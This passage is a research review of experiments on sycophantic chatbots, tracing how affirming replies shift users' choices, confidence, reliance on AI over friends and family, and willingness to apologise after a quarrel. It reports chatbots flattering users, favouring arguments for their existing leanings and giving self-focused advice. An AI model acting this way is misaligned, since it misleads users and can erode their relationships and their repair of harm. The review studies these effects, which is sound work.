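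In another experiment, with 592 people, a single conversation with the affirming chatbot made people feel more strongly that they had already talked the matter through enough (d = 0.26). They also expected that it would take more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand them (d = 0.18). Both effects are small, but they suggest that approval could reduce repair indirectly. If Maya feels she has said all she needs to say, she may not phone the blunt sister who would have told her to call Tom.

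### Thirty decisions with and without a chatbot

The most thorough evidence on the effect of using AI at all comes from decisions that mostly involve money. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) recruited 1,510 American adults and gave each ten decisions drawn at random from a set of 30, most of them with real money at stake. Some had a correct answer, such as working out a tax bill, while others depended on what the participant valued, such as how much of $3 to send to a stranger. The tasks came from an earlier study by other researchers, so Conlon and Schwardmann could not choose ones that suited a particular result.

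Participants read about a decision and said which way they were leaning. For each task, they were then randomly assigned either to decide immediately or to talk first with one of two chatbots for two and a half to four minutes. Both chatbots were instructed to be friendly and brief, and one was also instructed to help people "feel confident in the way they're leaning and the reasons they provide".

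The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic even without that instruction. On average, 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning, compared with 77% for the more sycophantic chatbot.

Conlon and Schwardmann then measured the gap between the average choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions. The gap was 1.03 standard deviations without a chat. After a chat with the ordinary chatbot, it was 0.22 standard deviations smaller, or about a fifth. Each side moved by only about 0.11 standard deviations, so the effect on a typical person was slight. If agreeable replies push people further in the direction they already lean, the gap should have widened.

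The table shows how each chatbot changed the gap between the two sides compared with no chat. Negative numbers mean the gap narrowed, and the ranges are 95% confidence intervals. For three yes-or-no tasks, the two middle rows use people's certainty instead of their choice, which makes the estimates for the ordinary chatbot somewhat smaller.

| Gap between people leaning opposite ways | Ordinary chatbot | More sycophantic chatbot |
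|---|---|---|
| Choices in all 30 tasks | −0.22 (−0.28 to −0.15) | −0.03 (−0.10 to 0.04) |
| Choices in the 8 moral tasks | −0.07 (−0.21 to 0.07) | 0.08 (−0.07 to 0.22) |
| Choices in the 22 other tasks | −0.16 (−0.25 to −0.07) | −0.03 (−0.12 to 0.05) |
| Confidence in the direction they leaned | −0.07 (−0.14 to 0.00) | 0.12 (0.05 to 0.19) |

The more sycophantic chatbot had no detectable effect on these choices compared with no chat. But it left people 0.18 standard deviations further apart than the ordinary chatbot did, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance.

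The more sycophantic chatbot also made people more confident in the option they leaned toward, but it didn't change what they chose. Measuring only their confidence would have overestimated the effect on what they did.

In the eight moral tasks, people decided, for example, whether to share a contest winner's prize with the loser or hide information from a customer for profit. The ordinary chatbot's estimated effect on these choices was small, and its interval includes zero. Conlon and Schwardmann say the moderating effect occurred in both moral and non-moral tasks, because the two estimates did not differ significantly (p = 0.30). But moral tasks made up only about a quarter of the decisions, so the trial could easily have missed a difference. It did not establish that an ordinary chatbot makes moral choices either more moderate or more extreme.

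In most of the moral tasks, the higher choice was the more generous or honest one. After talking to the more sycophantic chatbot, people who had leaned towards the higher choice moved 0.14 standard deviations further that way (0.04 to 0.24). People who had leaned the other way, if anything, also moved slightly towards generosity, by 0.06 (−0.04 to 0.16). These are two results among dozens, so they deserve little weight, but they give no sign that agreeable replies made people treat others worse.

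Conlon and Schwardmann described their design to 249 experts in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields and asked them to predict the results. About 85% correctly predicted that the ordinary chatbot would be sycophantic, and 82% predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would drive people's choices apart. Only six predicted both that the ordinary chatbot would bring choices closer together and that sycophancy would work against this. The 110 experts who also forecast results for individual tasks expected choices to move apart by an average of 0.13 standard deviations in the moral tasks and 0.06 in the others. The experts' mistake is a reason for caution about the intuitive argument that a chatbot that agrees with people must make them more extreme, though it doesn't make the finding any stronger.

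### How an agreeable chatbot can moderate a choice

In one of the tasks, three strangers each had $3 and secretly decided how much to put into a shared fund. Each dollar in the fund grew to $1.20, and the three then split the total equally. Someone who contributed a dollar therefore got 40 cents back, losing 60 cents, while the other two gained 40 cents each. Each person ended up with $3.60 if everyone contributed everything, compared with $3 if nobody contributed.

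One participant told the ordinary chatbot that they were leaning towards contributing little. It replied that holding back was tempting, but that everyone would end up with less if all three thought that way. It later called the participant's instinct generous and suggested giving 40–50% as a compromise. It also worked out the payoffs and said that contributing nothing would pay best. The participant contributed $1.61.

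Another participant with the same leaning talked to the more sycophantic chatbot. It replied that their past experience was a valuable guide and that protecting their own interests could spare them disappointment, and the participant contributed nothing. These two conversations show how an effect could arise, but they are too few to establish an average effect.

Conlon and Schwardmann offer three possible explanations. The first is that people who lean towards keeping their money have usually already thought of the reasons for keeping it. If a chatbot gives them three reasons for keeping it and two for contributing, the three may be familiar and the two new. They would then learn only reasons to contribute, even though the reply favours keeping the money. The second is that a little validation may make people more receptive to advice, and the third is that users may discount flattery they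 have come to expect.

Several results suggest that information caused the effect. On tasks with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot reduced people's errors by 0.12 standard deviations. The balance of arguments in a conversation predicted the conversation's influence better than how agreeable or flattering the chatbot sounded. Extra thinking time is an unlikely explanation, because the effect was no larger in tasks where people took longer. The moderation also doesn't seem to have been a reaction against obvious flattery, since more sycophancy led to less moderation.

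The ordinary chatbot's sycophancy may still have reduced its moderating effect. Raising the share of supporting considerations from 62% to 77% reduced moderation by 0.18 standard deviations, or about 0.012 per percentage point. If the same rate applied below 62%, a chatbot that gave equal numbers of arguments on both sides would have narrowed the gap by about 0.36 standard deviations instead of 0.22. This is an extrapolation, because the trial had no such chatbot.

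If arguments matter more than praise, the neutral chatbot that Ibrahim and colleagues built may have been less neutral than it sounded. Deleting "that's completely understandable" from a reply leaves the reply's arguments unchanged. If the first draft gave Maya three reasons why it was fine to tell Priya and one why it wasn't, the edited version might do the same. Such one-sidedness would shrink the difference between the two chatbots' effects and make approval look less influential than it is. Ibrahim and colleagues did check that the chatbot behaved as intended, so the problem may be slight.

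### From sharing money to wronging a friend

Maya's situation differs from these decisions in ways that could matter a lot. The participants hadn't acted yet, so they could change their minds without admitting a fault, whereas Maya would have to admit that she broke a promise. Some of their choices cost a stranger a dollar or two, but nobody had to face a friend they had hurt or excuse something they had already done. If approval works by relieving guilt or dissonance, a trial in which people felt little of either would miss most of its effect.

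The chatbot also received a fairer description of the problem than Maya would give. Conlon and Schwardmann wrote an opening message for each task that described the decision and the participant's leaning, and participants edited it in only about 14% of conversations. Any well-informed outsider could usually point out what people had overlooked, such as how the shared fund paid out, but no outsider could point out the promise that Maya left out of her message.

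Conlon and Schwardmann caution that sycophancy may have stronger effects where people's identity or ego is at stake, and cite the Stanford experiments as a hint of this. Their results are probably more relevant to whether Maya calls Tom than to how she judges what she did. She has already told Priya, but she hasn't decided whether to call Tom, and she may tell the chatbot she is leaning towards leaving him alone. An ordinary chatbot might agree that this respects his feelings and add that he could take her silence for indifference. If she hadn't thought of that, it might change her mind.

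Moderation can also work against repair. Someone about to apologise might hear that their friend probably needs space, and delay the apology. Moving people's choices closer together improves them only if the extreme choices were mistakes, and it often isn't a mistake to apologise promptly and fully.

People who use AI for personal advice were not easier to sway in this trial. The more sycophantic chatbot brought their choices slightly closer together (−0.11) but had no clear effect on other people's (0.07), and the two estimates differed significantly. However, this was one of many subgroup comparisons, and the advice was about tasks such as saving and betting. No trial with a no-chat group appears to have measured how right people thought they had been to hurt someone, or whether they would apologise.

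### When an ordinary chatbot resembles an affirming one

Political opinions are closer to Maya's case in one respect, because people often care about having been right. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 3,285 people, four political topics and four language models, and found that agreeable chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme. But Conlon and Schwardmann, who discuss the experiments, note that standard models had no effect, and that models instructed to agree or disagree shifted attitudes only some of the time.

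An ordinary chatbot doesn't seem to have moderated political attitudes as it did choices about money. This may be because people have already heard the main arguments on a polarised issue, so a short conversation adds little. These experiments also provide limited evidence about apologies, because people can change a political opinion without admitting that they hurt a friend.

In experiments described in PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*, agreeable chatbots also raised people's opinion of themselves relative to other people. Ibrahim and colleagues found no such rise over three weeks, so the effect may fade, or it may depend on what the agreeable chatbot is compared with.

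Hall and Hart (2026) studied problems much more like Maya's. According to Lee's (2026) Korean-language account, *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*, 438 people each chose a relationship problem that mattered to them and discussed it with a validating chatbot, a challenging one or a popular model in its default form. People liked the validating chatbot more, enjoyed the conversation more and were more eager to use it again. Those with the challenging chatbot felt they had learned more, wrote longer replies and explained their thinking in more depth. The default model had much the same effects as the validating one on liking, enjoyment and depth of engagement.

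A trial that compares an affirming chatbot with an ordinary one will understate the effect of approval if the ordinary one already approves of what users do in their relationships.

The evidence of similarity is fairly weak, though. With about 146 people in each group, the experiment would miss a small difference (d = 0.2) more than half the time. Lee also notes that the experiment measured signs of engagement rather than whether people made better decisions.

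Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, found a similar resemblance when people tried to work out the rule behind sequences of numbers, which was that the numbers were even. Someone who suspected that the numbers rose by two might get 8, 10 and 12 from an agreeable chatbot. That sequence fits both the wrong guess and the real rule, so it can make the person more confident without bringing them closer to the answer.

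A default chatbot had effects indistinguishable from those of a chatbot that researchers had instructed to confirm people's guesses about a rule. People who used the default chatbot became slightly more confident (d = 0.24). Among people who instead saw random sequences of even numbers, 29.5% found the rule, nearly five times the share among those who used the default chatbot.

An ordinary chatbot moderated people's choices about money but confirmed their mistakes about numbers, probably because only its replies about money gave people something they didn't already have. In the shared-fund task, it brought up what would happen if the other two players also held back. In the number task, it supplied examples based on the person's own guess.

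If the chatbot only elaborates on Maya's story, by explaining why a worried friend would confide in Priya, it gives her more reasons to believe what she already wants to. If it instead asks what Tom said when he told her the news, she will have to decide whether to mention the promise.

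## Three weeks of advice from an agreeable chatbot

If Maya consults a chatbot several times a week, its approval could gradually change how she sees herself or make her less inclined to talk to anyone else. An experiment that measures people once, minutes after a single conversation, can't detect these effects. Ibrahim and colleagues followed 1,364 American adults for three weeks, in what they describe as the first longitudinal experiment on sycophantic AI.

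### Twelve conversations

The researchers recruited 1,400 people whose mix of ages, genders and ethnicities matched the US census. They randomly assigned each person to an affirming chatbot, a neutral one, a challenging one or no chatbot. People with a chatbot had four conversations a week, 12 in all. For each conversation, they picked one of 16 personal advice topics, covering matters such as relationships, career decisions and everyday habits. Each conversation had to last between 7 and 20 turns.

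The trial had four primary outcomes. Before and after the three weeks, participants reported how well other people understood them and completed measures of intellectual humility (accepting that one's own views may be wrong) and self-enhancement (rating oneself more favourably than others). Each week, they reported how inclined they were to seek personal advice from the chatbot and from close friends and family. Other questions covered their mood, their social life and what they did with the advice.

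People who weren't given a chatbot completed only the first and last surveys and had no task in between. They may have kept using their own chatbots, so they didn't necessarily go without AI.

For outcomes measured before and after, Ibrahim and colleagues compared final scores, adjusting for each person's starting score. They corrected for comparing the affirming group with several others and kept people in their original groups even if they dropped out. In the chatbot groups, 84.3% of people completed all 12 sessions, and 90% of the group without a chatbot completed both surveys. Dropout didn't differ significantly between groups. The analysis still assumes that the recorded answers can account for whose data are missing. This might not hold if, for example, people left because a chatbot had started to annoy them.

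The table compares the affirming chatbot with the neutral one.

| Outcome | Cohen's d | p |
|---|---|---|
| Intellectual humility | 0.01 | 0.861 |
| Rating oneself above the average person | 0.06 | 0.263 |
| Rating oneself above specific people in one's life | 0.11 | 0.080 |
| Feeling understood by other people | −0.08 | 0.295 |
| Inclination to ask AI, relative to close people | 0.19 | 0.034 (corrected) |
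| Satisfaction with real social contact | −0.20 | 0.022 (corrected) |
| Time spent with others | −0.03 | 0.719 (corrected) |

### No clear change in self-image

Three weeks of approval didn't make people noticeably less humble or more inclined to think they were better than average. If chatbots steadily inflated users' opinions of themselves, 12 conversations should have produced some sign of it.

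The trial couldn't rule out small changes, though. Estimates derived from the p-values put the highest plausible effect at about 0.17 for comparisons with the average person and 0.23 for comparisons with specific people. The second figure is larger than either of the trial's two significant effects in the table. It also concerns the comparison most relevant to a quarrel, because Maya has fallen out with a specific person, Tom. A larger trial might find that approval makes people think slightly better of themselves relative to those they know.

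Even a firm null result on these measures would be weak evidence about how Maya judges what she did. Someone can accept that their opinions may be mistaken and still be sure that they were right to tell a friend's secret. People also draw on years of evidence when they compare themselves with the average person. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Maya's view of herself is an average over 200 things she has done, and the chatbot persuades her to rate 12 of them a full point higher. Her overall rating would rise by only 0.06 points, which no trial of this size could detect. Approval could therefore distort every judgment people discuss with a chatbot and leave their general opinion of themselves almost unchanged.

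The study measured how certain people felt of their own perspective after each session. This was its closest measure of how right or wrong they thought they had been to hurt someone, which none of the primary outcomes covered directly. People who used the affirming chatbot were more certain than those who used the challenging one, but not significantly more certain than those who used the neutral one. This fits the suspicion that criticism accounts for much of the gap in the Stanford live chat.

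In the single-conversation experiment with 391 people, the affirming chatbot also scored higher than the neutral one for giving people confidence and clarity about what to do next (d = 0.39). Maya could therefore have a clearer plan, such as waiting for Tom to get in touch, without being any surer that she was right to tell Priya.

### The chatbot compared with friends and family

Participants generally preferred to take personal problems to close friends and family rather than to the AI. On a 7-point scale, the gap between their inclination to ask close people and to ask the AI was 0.37 points smaller in the affirming chatbot group than in the neutral group. By the end, the affirming group was nearly as inclined to ask the chatbot as to ask people close to them.

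This difference appeared early and persisted, so it isn't evidence of an influence that grows each week. Among the session measures, only people's sense that the AI understood them rose over time. It rose in both groups, and faster in the affirming group, even though the chatbot kept no record of earlier conversations.

Ibrahim and colleagues estimated that feeling understood by the AI could account for 59% of the shift towards asking it for advice. Finding the conversations helpful could account for 48%, and feeling better for 34%. The figures add up to more than 100% because the explanations overlap. People who feel understood also tend to find a conversation helpful. The researchers assigned people to chatbots at random but couldn't assign them to feel understood, so the percentages don't establish what caused the shift.

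People who used the affirming chatbot were also less satisfied with their real social interactions, averaging 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, though both groups were fairly content. Ibrahim and colleagues registered this outcome as exploratory, so it is weaker evidence than a confirmed prediction. Blaming the other people involved doesn't seem to explain the difference, since the team's separate study of 1,099 people found no increase in blame after one conversation.

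The researchers suggest that the chatbot raised the standard for feeling understood. In the neutral group, people felt 0.56 points better understood by other people than by the AI. In the affirming group the gap was 0.13 points, and this narrower gap statistically accounted for 41% of the difference in satisfaction. But someone who has had a lonely week might give low ratings to both their social life and how well people understand them, which would link the two answers even if neither caused the other.

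The satisfaction questions appear to have been part of the weekly surveys, which people without a chatbot didn't take. If so, the trial can't show whether the affirming chatbot made people less satisfied or the neutral one made them more satisfied. The second is plausible, since a chatbot that sets out several perspectives might help people get on with each other.

### Feeling that the matter is closed

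Shorter experiments help explain why approval might compete with a friend's advice. Ibrahim and colleagues asked 228 people to describe a situation they wanted advice on, then rate what they would want from discussing it with either a close person or an AI. People wanted much more understanding and care from a close person than from an AI (d = 0.77), and more validation and recognition of their strengths (d = 0.64). They wanted about as much practical advice from one as from the other.

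The affirming chatbot still gave people what they mainly wanted from other people. After one conversation, they rated it above the neutral chatbot for understanding and care (d = 0.54) and for validation, but not for practical advice. Maya might ask a chatbot for a sensible opinion and receive the comfort she would normally get from her sister.

In the experiment with 592 people, the affirming chatbot also made people expect that getting a confidant to understand them would take more effort (d = 0.18) and feel more strongly that they had talked enough (d = 0.26). Both effects were somewhat larger when the confidant was a friend or relative (d = 0.21 and 0.29) than when it was a romantic partner. People chose the confidant before the chat, so the chatbot couldn't have influenced that choice. But the experiment measured only what people expected of a conversation with their confidant, and the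 conversation itself might have been no harder than usual.

### How this could lead to fewer apologies

If a chatbot's approval kept Maya from mentioning the quarrel to her blunt sister, it could therefore make her less likely to repair the harm, even without changing her opinion of what she did. Ibrahim and colleagues argue more generally that friends and family can correct a chatbot's distortions by pushing back, but only if people still talk to them.

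| Step | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| Approval makes people feel they have talked about a problem enough | Shown after one conversation |
| Approval makes people relatively more inclined to ask the chatbot than close people | Shown over three weeks, as a stated inclination |
| People discuss the problem with fewer others | Inferred |
| Some of those others would have objected to what the person did | Inferred |
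| Their objection would have led to an apology | Inferred |

The finding that people spent no less time with others doesn't rule out the third step. Maya could still have dinner with her sister every Sunday but not talk about Tom. To test this step, researchers would have to ask people whom they had told about the problem and what they heard in response.

The comparison with a neutral chatbot also can't show whether using AI at all displaces human advice. Both groups talked to a chatbot, so if doing that replaced conversations with friends, it would have done so in both groups, and the difference between the groups would be close to zero.

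A better test is to take AI away from people who already use it. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to stop using AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, assigned at random. A browser extension blocked the main services. Compared with the one-day group, the two-week group interacted with people in person more often (by 0.18 standard deviations), reported more social support (0.10) and felt less lonely (0.10). The difference in daily social contact grew over the two weeks.

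In 7.7% of the written comments from the two-week group, people mentioned going to others for help or company they would otherwise have sought from AI. Only about 20 people said this, and their examples included asking relatives for recipes and brainstorming with colleagues. Still, a call about a recipe can easily turn into a conversation about why Tom isn't answering.

This is the best evidence that AI use displaces human contact, but it concerns AI use in general, not the effect of AI's approval of its users. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly to get things done, and only 3.2% of the topics in their collected conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection. They also knew they had given up AI and may have expected to become more sociable. About 14% of the two-week group dropped out before the final survey, compared with 26% of the one-day group, although a reanalysis that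 allowed for this gave similar results.

Evidence over a longer period is weaker. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, where people talk to invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. At follow-up, those who used chatbots more for companionship, or confided in them more, spent less time with people in person (standardised associations of −0.14 to −0.17). But the researchers measured chatbot use and in-person time in the same survey, so people may have turned to chatbots because they had fewer friends to see. Users of companion characters may also differ from people who ask ChatGPT about a quarrel.

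It is also doubtful that a friend would object. Lemay and colleagues found that close confidants tend to endorse people's complaints about an outsider. If Maya's friends would have told her she had done nothing wrong, she loses little by asking a chatbot instead.

Even if every step holds, the effect on a single quarrel could be very small. Suppose that 40 of 100 people in Maya's position would normally discuss the quarrel with someone, and that the chatbot's approval reduces this to 36. Suppose also that half of the confidants would urge an apology, and that their urging raises the chance of one from 30% to 50%. Two of the four lost conversations would have included that urging, so there would be 0.4 fewer apologies per 100 people. A trial would need more than 200,000 people in each group to detect that reliably. If the chatbot replaced all 40 conversations, the loss would be 4 apologies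 per 100, so the size of the effect depends heavily on how many people stop talking to others about their quarrels.

### Advice that favours the user

The affirming chatbot could also reduce repair by recommending other actions. A content analysis in the supplement to the three-week trial found that its advice was less prosocial and more self-focused than the other chatbots' advice. The article's footnote on this result doesn't give the size of the difference. Such a chatbot might suggest that Maya protect her own peace of mind for a while, whereas a neutral one might suggest that she write to Tom.

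People with the affirming chatbot also reported stronger intentions to act on its advice than people with the neutral one. Together, these findings show how a chatbot could plausibly make people treat others worse without persuading them that their earlier conduct was right. They also make the effect of approval harder to isolate in this trial, because the affirming group received different recommendations as well as more agreement. In the Stanford live chat, by contrast, the chatbots could suggest an action only if the user asked.

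Ibrahim and colleagues collected reports of what people did with the advice, but their main results cover only what people intended to do. People seem to follow AI's personal advice fairly often. In an earlier study by Luettgau and colleagues, cited in *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), people reported acting on AI advice about health, careers and relationships after a 20-minute conversation. But less prosocial advice about a career or a personal habit needn't harm anyone, and a trial would have to examine conversations about real quarrels to find out whether such advice discourages apologies.

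### An old model without a memory

All three chatbots ran on a version of GPT-4o from November 2024, although the experiments took place between January and April 2026. The study required participants to have four conversations a week on topics they chose from a fixed list. Maya would go to a chatbot when something had upset her, and might return to the same quarrel every evening until Tom answered. The trial may therefore underestimate the effect of a chatbot repeatedly approving of the same act, which none of its outcomes measured separately.

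The chatbots did not remember earlier conversations, whereas many commercial ones can. Akbulut and colleagues tested whether personalisation changes how people respond to a chatbot. For five days, 992 people spent 15–20 minutes a day seeking advice on set relationship topics, including how to repair a strained relationship. One chatbot received summaries of their previous conversations, another received details from a questionnaire, and a third received neither. How close people felt to the AI, and how competent and useful they found it, changed mainly because of repeated use, not personalisation. The lack of memory may therefore matter less than it appears to, at least over a few days.

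But personalisation did affect how people shared information and responded to advice. Akbulut and colleagues did not vary how much the chatbots approved of their users. A chatbot that remembered Maya's devotion to her father might find more reasons to excuse her. But if she had confessed a year ago to talking about Tom's divorce, it could bring up the episode she had left out.

Ibrahim and colleagues took their final measurements at the end of the three weeks. They did not follow up to see whether participants still thought of the chatbot as almost as good a source of advice as a friend, or whether their satisfaction with other people recovered after the conversations stopped.

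## How long a change in moral judgment lasts after one conversation

If a chatbot convinces Maya one evening that it was fine to tell Priya, it matters whether she still thinks so two weeks later, because Tom may not answer her messages until then. Neither the Stanford experiments nor the three-week trial included a follow-up, so the closest evidence comes from a small Hong Kong experiment. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), Teng, Zhong and colleagues had a chatbot argue with participants about other people's misdeeds, then asked them to judge the same misdeeds again about two weeks later.

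### Eight misdeeds and a chatbot with an aim

The 53 participants were young adults recruited through the University of Hong Kong. They judged eight acts that an earlier group had found moderately immoral, such as a manager promoting a relative who does her job badly, or a judge taking a criminal case in which the defendant is a friend. They rated each act from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral) and said how much punishment it deserved. After rating an act, they talked with a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the act again.

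For four of the acts, the chatbot discussed what had happened and tried to change the participant's mind. If the first rating was above 5, it argued for leniency, for example by bringing up the person's motives or the pressure they were under. If the rating was below 5, it argued for a stricter view by pointing to foreseeable harm or better alternatives. If the rating was exactly 5, it picked a direction at random. It was instructed not to reveal this aim. For the other four acts, a different chatbot made small talk on a neutral topic, such as whether cats or dogs are better.

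After 14 to 16 days, 47 people rated all eight acts again. Only 26 of them had rated any of the discussed acts low enough for the chatbot to argue for strictness, so the analysis of those arguments includes fewer people.

| Acts | People | First rating | After the chat | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for leniency | 47 | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Small talk, same people | 47 | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |
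| Chatbot argued for strictness | 26 | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Small talk, same people | 26 | 5.40 | 5.40 | 5.37 |

Ratings moved in the direction the chatbot argued for and had not moved back two weeks later. Teng and colleagues conclude that the changes lasted and grew stronger, but ratings of the small-talk acts also fell a little by the follow-up. If we subtract that fall, the effect of arguing for leniency was 0.47 points both right after the chat and two weeks later.

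### Effect sizes that don't fit the other figures

The article's abstract gives Cohen's d as 0.735 to 1.576 immediately after the chat and 1.038 to 2.069 at the follow-up, but the results section gives the highest value as 2.269. A d of 0.8 already counts as large, so these would be unusually large effects for such short conversations.

The reported values of d are probably mislabelled standard deviations. When the same people give two ratings, researchers can calculate d by dividing the average change by the standard deviation of the changes. Two weeks after the chatbot argued for strictness, ratings had risen by an average of 1.48 points. If 2.269 is the standard deviation of those changes, d is 1.48 / 2.269, or 0.65. With 26 people, that fits the reported p-value of 0.008, whereas a d of 2.269 would give a p-value many millions of times smaller. The other values fit in the same way. If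 this explanation is right, arguing for strictness had an effect of 0.79 after the chat and 0.65 two weeks later, and arguing for leniency had an effect of 0.61 and then 0.64. These effects are still substantial, but they show no sign of strengthening.

The direct comparison with the small-talk chatbot gives smaller effects. For each person, Teng and colleagues expressed the change in ratings as a share of the first rating. For the discussed acts, they counted a change as positive if it went the way the chatbot wanted. The two chatbots differed with t = 3.514 among 51 people after the chat and t = 2.081 among 45 people at the follow-up. The t statistic is the average difference divided by its standard error, so dividing it by the square root of the number of people gives d:

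after the chat: 3.514 / √51 ≈ 0.49

two weeks later: 2.081 / √45 ≈ 0.31

The article prints 0.181 and 0.413 instead, which would mean the effect more than doubled. These also look like standard deviations, but the first fits only if the small-talk average, printed as −0.020, should be −0.002.

The average difference between the chatbots grew from roughly 10 percentage points to 13 at follow-up, but the changes in people's judgments also varied much more by then. The follow-up difference is only just significant (p = 0.043), and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.4 to 25 percentage points. The lasting effect could therefore be substantial or almost zero.

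### Regression to the mean

A bigger problem is that the ratings might have moved in the same directions without any persuasion. Unusually high or low measurements tend to be followed by ones closer to the average, an effect called regression to the mean.

Suppose a student's settled view of the manager is 5, but depending on her mood she is equally likely to answer 4, 5 or 6. Suppose also that she ignores everything the chatbot tells her. If she first answers 6, the chatbot argues for leniency, and two weeks later her answer will be one point lower on average. If she first answers 4, the chatbot argues for strictness, and her later answer will be one point higher on average. In both cases, the chatbot will seem to have persuaded her.

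Averaging the small-talk acts hides this drift because high and low first ratings drift in opposite directions. The direct comparison has a similar flaw. For example, one rating might drift from 7 to 6 and another from 3 to 4. If these were discussed acts, both changes would count as successes for the chatbot, and the average would be 24%. If they were small-talk acts, the changes would count as −14% and +33%, and the average would be about 10%. Drift alone would produce this difference of 14 percentage points, which is about as large as the one Teng and colleagues found at the follow-up.

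How much drift to expect depends on how consistently people rate the same act. If m is the average rating, x is a person's first rating and r is the correlation between ratings two weeks apart, the expected second rating is:

m + r × (x − m)

If ratings average 5.5 and first and second ratings have a correlation of 0.8, drift towards the average should lower a first rating of 7.48 to about 7.08 and raise one of 3.19 to about 3.65. Drift would then account for 0.40 of the 0.67-point fall after the chatbot argued for leniency, and 0.46 of the 1.48-point rise after it argued for strictness. With a correlation of 0.66, which wouldn't be surprising for a single question, drift would account for the whole fall but only about half of the rise. The change towards strictness is therefore harder to attribute to drift, though it comes from only 26 people.

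Teng and colleagues checked for this problem by comparing ratings of the discussed acts with ratings that had also started above or below 5 but were followed by small talk. Immediately after the conversations, ratings of the discussed acts had changed significantly more in both directions. This is good evidence of a short-term effect, although people who had just chatted about pets could easily remember their first answer and repeat it. A conversation about the act that didn't push people either way would have been a better comparison.

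They then compared ratings from the end of the chat with ratings from the follow-up. Ratings of the highly rated small-talk acts fell significantly, which they attribute to regression to the mean, while ratings of the acts for which the chatbot had argued for leniency stayed about the same. They interpret this as lasting persuasion. But if only the small-talk ratings fell, the difference between the two groups shrank. For instance, if those ratings fell by 0.4 points over the two weeks, the chatbot's effect would have dropped from about 0.5 points to less than 0.3.

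For the acts on which the chatbot had argued for strictness, the same comparison was not significant (p = 0.12). According to the supplement, those ratings decreased further by the follow-up, but the averages in the article rose from 4.44 to 4.67. Teng and colleagues don't report the most useful comparison, which is the change from the first rating to the follow-up among acts that were initially rated similarly.

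### Judging strangers is different from judging oneself

Even a firm result would only partly apply to Maya. The participants judged strangers, so they had no guilt to relieve and nobody to apologise to. The chatbot also argued against their first answer, whereas an affirming chatbot supports what the user did. The part in which the chatbot argued for leniency is the closest match, because it could bring up motives and pressures, much as an affirming chatbot might to excuse Maya. But those participants began by condemning the act, at about 7.5 out of 9, and Maya probably judges herself less harshly.

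Punishment ratings are somewhat closer to repair, because they concern what should happen after a wrong. The chatbot changed them slightly at first (p = 0.026), but the overall difference was no longer significant two weeks later (p = 0.62). When the chatbot had argued for strictness, however, punishment ratings were significantly higher only at the follow-up. These inconsistent results can't show whether people's willingness to make amends would recover sooner than their judgment of the act.

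Participants found both chatbots about equally likeable and convincing. Teng and colleagues infer from this that participants didn't notice the attempt to influence them. This doesn't follow, since people can like someone even when they notice that person is arguing with them.

### How long persuasion lasts on other subjects

Larger experiments have tracked how long chatbots' arguments affect beliefs and political opinions. In one of the best known, *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence over three rounds of conversation. In the first experiment, belief fell 16.8 points more on a 100-point scale than in a control group that discussed something else. The difference had not changed noticeably ten days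 or two months later. Even if everyone who missed the follow-up had gone back to their original belief, the difference would still have been 12.7 points.

Belief fell by only about 1% in the control group, so downward drift can't explain the result, though some ratings would probably have drifted down anyway because the experiment included only believers. The Hong Kong experiment had no equivalent comparison at its follow-up.

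The journal Science later warned readers about errors in the analysis. According to Phelan, in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently, and a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. In September 2026 they released corrected data, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, with 748 people in the first experiment and 1,346 in the second. They still report that the effect lasted two months. According to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students reproduced the article's results in two independent experiments.

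Political opinions seem to revert faster. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had chatbots argue for positions on British political issues. A month after a conversation with GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of its immediate effect remained. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, contacted 2,782 people again after five to ten months. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9 (confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The effect of human persuaders, who included champion debaters and professional fundraisers, had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

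One of the 2026 experiments also measured behavior. After talking to an AI about Save the Children, people gave the charity 21 pence more of a £1 bonus than a control group did. The researchers could no longer detect an effect about four and a half months later, when participants received another £1 to divide.

Simply learning what other people think has a shorter-lived influence. The Association for Psychological Science's *Personal Judgments Are Swayed by Group Opinion, but Only for 3 Days* describes a study from Huang, Kendrick and Yu's *Conformity to the Opinions of Other People* (2014). Students rated how attractive 280 faces were and then saw what was supposedly the average of 200 other students' ratings. They moved towards the group's opinion, but the effect lasted no more than three days. *Social Norms Shift Preferences for Healthy and Unhealthy Foods* reports an influence that was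 still present after three days. People who had seen peers favour healthy food liked unhealthy food less than people who had seen no peer ratings (d = 0.60).

| What the influence changed | Time since then | Share of the effect left |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in a conspiracy theory | 2 months | About 100% |
| Political opinions, 2025 experiment | 1 month | 36–42% |
| Political opinions, 2026 experiments | 5–10 months | 14% |
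| Donations to charity | About 4.5 months | None detectable |
| Ratings of faces | More than 3 days | None detectable |

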